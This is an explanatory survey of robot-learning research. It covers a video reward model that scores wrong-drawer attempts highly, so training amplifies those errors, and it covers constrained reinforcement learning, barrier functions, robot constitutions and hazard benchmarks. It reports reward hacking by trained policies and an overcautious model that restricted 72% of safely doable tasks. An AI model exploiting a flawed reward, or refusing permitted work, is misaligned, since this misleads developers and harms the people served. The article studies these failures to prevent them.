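A developer who counts real successes would notice most of these problems, because the count stays near zero. A problem that grows while the robot improves at its task is harder to notice.

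### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem in a simulated robot arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. If it didn't, and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out, the researchers counted a *wrong-object failure*. They measured both distances in the simulator, so these results didn't depend on any reward model's judgment.

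The policy was a diffusion model trained on demonstrations. In each training run it made 5,040 new attempts, and Robometer, the video reward model from Liang and colleagues, scored them. Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. Other runs started from the same policy but used the simulator's true measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. The researchers also tried RoboReward, the model from Lee and colleagues, and Robometer's published recipe, which adds up predicted progress until the model detects success.

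Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margin of error on the last figure is 3.6 points, so training on true completion may not have changed wrong-object failures. These failures rose by at least 9 points in all five runs with Robometer. The task, the starting policy and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

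The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, for 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points), but each of the three Robometer policies had more such failures than any of the three completion policies.

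### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before using a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that this check is useful. In simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the performance of the policy trained on it, with a coefficient of 0.83.

A common measure for this check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

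On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and for those the AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

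(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.85.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Robometer seems to recognize the action but not which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top one, which were wrong-object failures under the original instruction, averaged only 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models may also give one attempt contradictory scores when the instruction is merely paraphrased.

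Robometer's weakness is surprising because Liang and colleagues had trained it to give no reward for doing a different task well. When they trained a real robot to move a bowl on a cluttered table, RoboReward wrongly reported success 45 times, often because the robot had handled another object, while Robometer made no false reports of success. Robometer also ranked the video of the requested task above one of a different task in 97.6% of test pairs. But different tasks are often easy to tell apart because their actions or scenes differ, whereas opening the upper drawer looks almost the same as opening the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot does the requested action to another object in the same scene.

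### How success and wrong actions grow together

On the drawer task, wrong-object failures only have to score above the policy's average attempt to become more common, even if successes score higher. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

This is enough because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's share by exp(reward/β), then rescales the shares to add up to one. Here is an example with round numbers and β = 0.5.

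| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 32% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 21% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 47% |

The average reward before training is 0.24, so pulling the wrong drawer scores much higher than a typical attempt. With training, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, and attempts in which little happens become less common.

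As β decreases, the average reward keeps rising. When it passes 0.5, at a β of about 0.18, wrong-object failures peak at 27%, and successes then begin to replace them. This happens only because successes score higher than wrong-object failures in the example. If the wrong object earned 0.7 instead of 0.5, then at β = 0.05 it would make up 86% of attempts, and success would fall to 14%, below where it started.

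Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Monitoring the success rate would have revealed that drop, but not the milder case in which successes and wrong-object failures both rise.

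The formula can only reweight what a policy already does, while real training can also produce new behavior, but the formula was still a fair guide here. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the increase in Robometer's score, the formula predicted a 9.7-point rise in success and a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures. The measured rises, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Stopping training earlier would have reduced the rise in wrong-object failures, but also the gain in success. In runs from another starting policy, both rates rose at each successive checkpoint.

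### A check before training

A developer can apply this rule before training, because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. The developer labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, then scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. If no simulator is available to supply the labels, a person can assign them by watching the videos.

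The attempts that a wrong action could replace depend on the task. On the drawer task, it could replace any other attempt. Luo and colleagues also tested a stacking task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a shift toward one position would replace correct stacks with wrong ones, or the reverse. The right comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks.

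When the second cube was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the wrong cube in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, and the researchers predicted no increase. In a third layout, the target was back in the less favored position, but in some attempts the wrong cube was blue, and Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy used the same rule for choosing a position whether the wrong cube was red or blue, and the combined scores favored the target's position, so the researchers again predicted no increase.

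All three predictions were right. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first layout and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. When the researchers trained on true success in the first layout, wrong stacks disappeared there too, so the policy could learn the task.

Across both tasks, the check was correct in all nine comparisons, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. It also did better than the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Across the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC. But the check can detect only failures that somebody has thought to label, so a developer who had put all failures in one category would have learned nothing from it about the upper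 drawer.

### Putting the other objects back

The same researchers also found a way to fix the reward without labels. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the recorded simulation and rendered the eight frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. They left the robot and the middle drawer as recorded, so an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked like one that had opened nothing.

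This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the physical arm, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and the success rate was about the same. In the stacking layout where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help.

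A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than a millimeter, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training under this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore each object's position, so it can't directly correct rewards computed from videos of a real robot. Re-rendering also hides side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase while opening the right drawer, the new frames would show the vase standing, and the robot would lose no reward for the damage.

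### What the success rate leaves out

Luo and colleagues tested two tasks in simulation and used a physical arm only for the drawer. Their policies were small models trained for a single task, not the vision-language-action models that developers use for general-purpose robots. A policy that understands instructions better might reach for the wrong object less often to begin with, leaving fewer of these errors for training to amplify. But the same problem can occur in a policy of any size if it sometimes acts on the wrong object and the reward model scores those attempts too highly.

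The success rate doesn't reveal the problem because it treats all failures alike. In most of the starting policy's failures, the robot achieved little. Training replaced many of these with attempts in which the robot acted confidently but often did the wrong thing. Some successes were flawed too. Across the eight runs with Robometer, about half of the 10-point rise in success came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out.

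Suppose the drawers hold medicines, and the robot hands the patient whatever is in the drawer it opens. If the right medicine counts as a benefit of 1, the wrong one as a loss of 2, and any other failure as 0, the average result per attempt at the simulated rates is 0.17 − 0.28 = −0.11 before training and 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23 after training on Robometer. The success rate rises by 10 points, but the average result for the patient is worse. To notice this, the developer would have to record which drawer the robot opened when it failed and whether it opened a second one when it succeeded.

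## What does harm mean when the output is a physical action?

A robot can hurt someone while carrying out a harmless instruction. If a user says "Bring my grandmother her tea," the robot may spill the tea on her or bump her walking frame. Training a chat assistant to be harmless largely means teaching it which requests to decline, which wouldn't help here because the robot should still bring the tea.

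*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways in which harmful actions differ from harmful text. Physical damage may be irreversible, so a filter can't correct it afterwards. A robot may have only milliseconds to react, which makes a slow safety check useless. Small errors also build up over a long task.

Stopping can be dangerous too. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of bed may let them fall, whereas a chat assistant that breaks off mid-reply usually leaves the user no worse off.

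*Physical safety* concerns force, speed and collisions, such as an arm striking a person. *Semantic safety* depends on what the objects are and who is nearby. A robot may carry a boiling pan across a kitchen without hitting anything and still endanger a child below it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Harmful commands, such as an order to push someone down the stairs, are the closest to what chat assistants learn to refuse.

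### Why a limit instead of a penalty?

The simplest way to discourage damage is to subtract it from the reward, much as GRAPE's collision-tuned version penalized collisions. But this lets success make up for damage. Suppose completing a task earns 10 points and each collision loses 1. An attempt that succeeds with five collisions scores 5, while a careful attempt that fails scores 0. If the developer raises the penalty to 3, the first attempt scores −5, and doing nothing becomes the better choice. The right penalty is hard to set because few people could say how many completed tasks make up for one injury.

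Many researchers therefore set a limit on harm and maximize the reward within it. They describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit b. Training should then

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

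where R(π) and C(π) are the total reward and total cost of an attempt, averaged over the attempts that policy π makes. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

To train the policy, developers combine the two into one quantity,

R(π) − λ [C(π) − b],

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. It acts as a price on harm, but the developer doesn't have to choose it. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it to

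max(0, λ + α [C(π) − b]),

where α is a small step size. If the limit is 2, the policy's average cost is 12 and α is 0.035, λ rises by 0.35. It keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The developer thus decides how much harm to tolerate instead of what each harm is worth. If the policy stays below the limit for long enough, however, λ can fall to zero, and training then gives the robot no reason to do less damage.

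### Five household hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this approach to vision-language-action models. Their simulated robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or fetch one from elsewhere. It incurred a cost of 1 for each violation, and there were five kinds:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
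- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces delicate things near its target.
- **Critical points:** it knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a hot stove.

The experiment compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success without any constraint, and with FLaRe-RS, which subtracts the safety costs from FLaRe's reward. SafeVLA's limit on safety cost was a fifth of the level at which FLaRe's cost had settled. The table shows the success rate in percent and the average safety cost per attempt.

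| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 | 12.4 | 91.2 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

On the fetch task, training for success alone tripled the cost of the imitation model. SafeVLA succeeded about as often as FLaRe at less than a fifth of its cost. (Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's fetch cost as 9.0, but the reported 84% reduction over all three tasks matches 8.1.)

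The penalty in FLaRe-RS reduced damage on two tasks but also lowered success, and it didn't help on the third. A different penalty might have worked better. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties in a separate test, and none that kept the cost within the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate.

The robot learns from the constraint to avoid only the hazards it meets in training. When the researchers trained it in single rooms without the five hazards, its violation count on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. Every violation also counts equally, whether the robot bumps a door or knocks a knife off a table. About eight violations per fetch attempt would still be far too many in a home, even if several came from one repeated collision.

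Zhang and colleagues also tested the robots on tasks they almost always failed. FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, often from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA's robot tended to explore carefully for a while and then stop moving. Stopping is sensible in an empty hallway, but none of the five hazards covers stopping at a dangerous moment.

### When the average hides a disaster

A limit on average cost permits rare disasters. If a robot completes 99 runs without damage and then does damage with a cost of 100 in the next, its average cost is 1. A robot that lightly bumps a table leg once in every run can have the same average, but most families would much prefer it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of individual runs, SafeVLA's worst run had 1/35 the cost of FLaRe's, so the worst cases did improve, although the constraint doesn't require this.

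Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, raise this objection and train the robot to consider whether it can still avoid harm. Let m be a safety margin that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it violates a constraint. Leaving out a discount for later events, the safety value of a state is

V(state) = max over policies of [min over future times of m].

The formula uses the worst future moment instead of a sum, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one violation. Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 centimeters from a glass door and needs 40 centimeters to stop. If it brakes when it is 50 centimeters away, it stops 10 centimeters from the door, so its safety value is 5. At 42 centimeters, it can stop no farther than 2 centimeters from the door, so its safety value is already −3, even though it hasn't yet crossed the 5-centimeter limit.

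ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate this value. Where the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy trains only on the task reward. Elsewhere, the policy trains only to raise the safety value. The margins come from a vision-language model, which rates camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving toward it.

In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's success rate was on average 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. On the fetch task, it succeeded 49% of the time with a cost of 5.5, compared with 34% and 9.0 for SafeVLA. Only attempts without violations count as successes here, which is why SafeVLA's rate is much lower than in its own paper. Tayal and Nambi report that costs fell by 57% on average, but the figures in their main table give between 47% and 55%, depending on how one averages them.

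The switch between the two kinds of training seems to matter. When the same safety network was used to set an ordinary penalty instead, success on a navigation task fell from 54% to 33%. Violations still occurred with the full method, so it does not guarantee safety in practice. The network only estimates the safety value from limited experience and imperfect ratings.

### Correcting movements as they happen

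Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, leave the policy unchanged and correct its movements while the robot works. In their system, AEGIS, a vision-language model names the obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate it, and the system encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in two imaginary ellipsoids. Let h be the distance between them. AEGIS then chooses the movement closest to the one the policy proposed that satisfies

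rate of change of h ≥ −10h.

At a distance of 10 centimeters, the gripper may approach at up to 1 meter per second. At 1 centimeter, the limit is 10 centimeters per second, and at zero it can't come any closer. This kind of rule is called a *control barrier function*, and applying it takes less than half a millisecond.

In 1,600 simulated attempts, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without collisions from 17% to 69%. In a simpler version where the gripper couldn't rotate, the share rose from 19% to 78%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68% in the full version, because collisions had often pushed objects into the robot's way.

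Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has located it correctly and enclosed it completely. Collisions still happened when the system picked the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which can hit things that the gripper avoids.

### Practicing in predicted video

Another way to avoid damage during training is to let the robot's accidents happen in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model that predicts what the camera would see after a series of movements. One network detects whether the predicted video shows success, and another estimates the probability of a collision at each step. The researchers trained these models on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks. Half of the attempts included collisions.

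The policy then trains on imagined attempts with GRPO. The algorithm calculates one advantage for reward and one for cost, and combines them as

advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage,

with λ again adjusted to keep the average cost within a limit. An attempt's cost is the average collision probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long uneventful stretch can't hide a brief collision. But the limit still applies to an average over attempts, so it doesn't rule out a rare bad one.

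On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA and 39.0% for the starting policy. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly tied, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a real robot, SafeDojo had the best average over five tasks, succeeding without a collision in 70% of attempts, but there were few trials.

AEGIS did worse than the starting policy in these tests, completing only 28.5% of tasks without a collision. Hu and colleagues tested it on a different policy, which may explain much of the disagreement. They also noticed that steering around an obstacle can put the arm in positions the policy rarely saw in training, where it may behave erratically. A safety layer that works well with one policy may therefore make another much less useful.

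### Written rules for robots

These methods mostly measure collisions and a few other visible hazards, so they wouldn't stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognize such dangers. They used language and image models to create risky situations from ordinary photographs and hospital injury reports, then asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. The answer depends on context, since picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg makes sense for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

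They also tested *constitutions*, lists of plain-language rules added to a model's prompt. A language model wrote rules to prevent the imagined accidents, then looked for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amended that rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being could prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimize harm.

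Five rounds of amendments to one 32-rule constitution raised agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%, averaged over two tests. Agreement rose from 79.1% to 86.7% in the ordinary test, and from 58.4% to 74.6% in a test where the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

Without any constitution, the same model scored 83.6% in the ordinary test. The original rules therefore seem to have made its judgments worse, and the amended ones improved them by only three points. The comparison isn't exact because the model judged whether an instruction violated the rules when it had a constitution, but whether the instruction was undesirable when it had none. The rules helped much more when the model's own judgment was unreliable. Amendments can also lower scores, as when the average for Asimov's three laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds.

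People can read and edit a constitution, which they can't easily do with a reward model. A factory could require its robots to stop when people are nearby, while a hospital needs robots that work around people. But the amended version of the 32 rules is about 34,000 characters long, so few people would check it closely. Models also have to interpret the rules. In a live test, one model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

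### Recognizing a hazard and avoiding it

A model that answers safety questions well may still control a robot badly. A question about whether an instruction is undesirable hints that something may be wrong. A robot making tea has to notice any danger through its cameras without that hint, then choose a safe movement and carry it out in time.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these steps with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. The largest models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time. On videos, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Even in written scenarios, the best models correctly judged the effect of a proposed action only 74% of the time.

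Models also had trouble respecting a robot's physical limits. When given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture, they broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases. Training one model on 200 examples with step-by-step reasoning, and penalizing it for pointing to forbidden objects, reduced its rate of violations below that of all the others.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on choosing whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure or hand over to a person. An answer counted as correct only if it chose the right response, explained any risk correctly and proposed a suitable next action. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences right. In sequences that called for precautions, when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response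 and identified the risk, it still proposed an inadequate next action 27.1% of the time.

More caution doesn't always make a robot safer. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its score on sequences from 13% to 27%. But it also restricted 72% of the tasks it could have carried out safely, up from 47%, and handed over to a person in 56% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, up from 7%. A robot that hands over while holding a hot pan may have to keep holding it if nobody is nearby to take over.

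These tests still measure written answers or points on a picture, and Cui and colleagues used generated images instead of a real robot. Other tests use moving robots in simulation, but *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that resetting a simulated episode doesn't show that a robot can recover physically. If a simulated robot breaks a glass, the glass is whole again at the start of the next attempt. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to notice the broken glass and keep people away from it.
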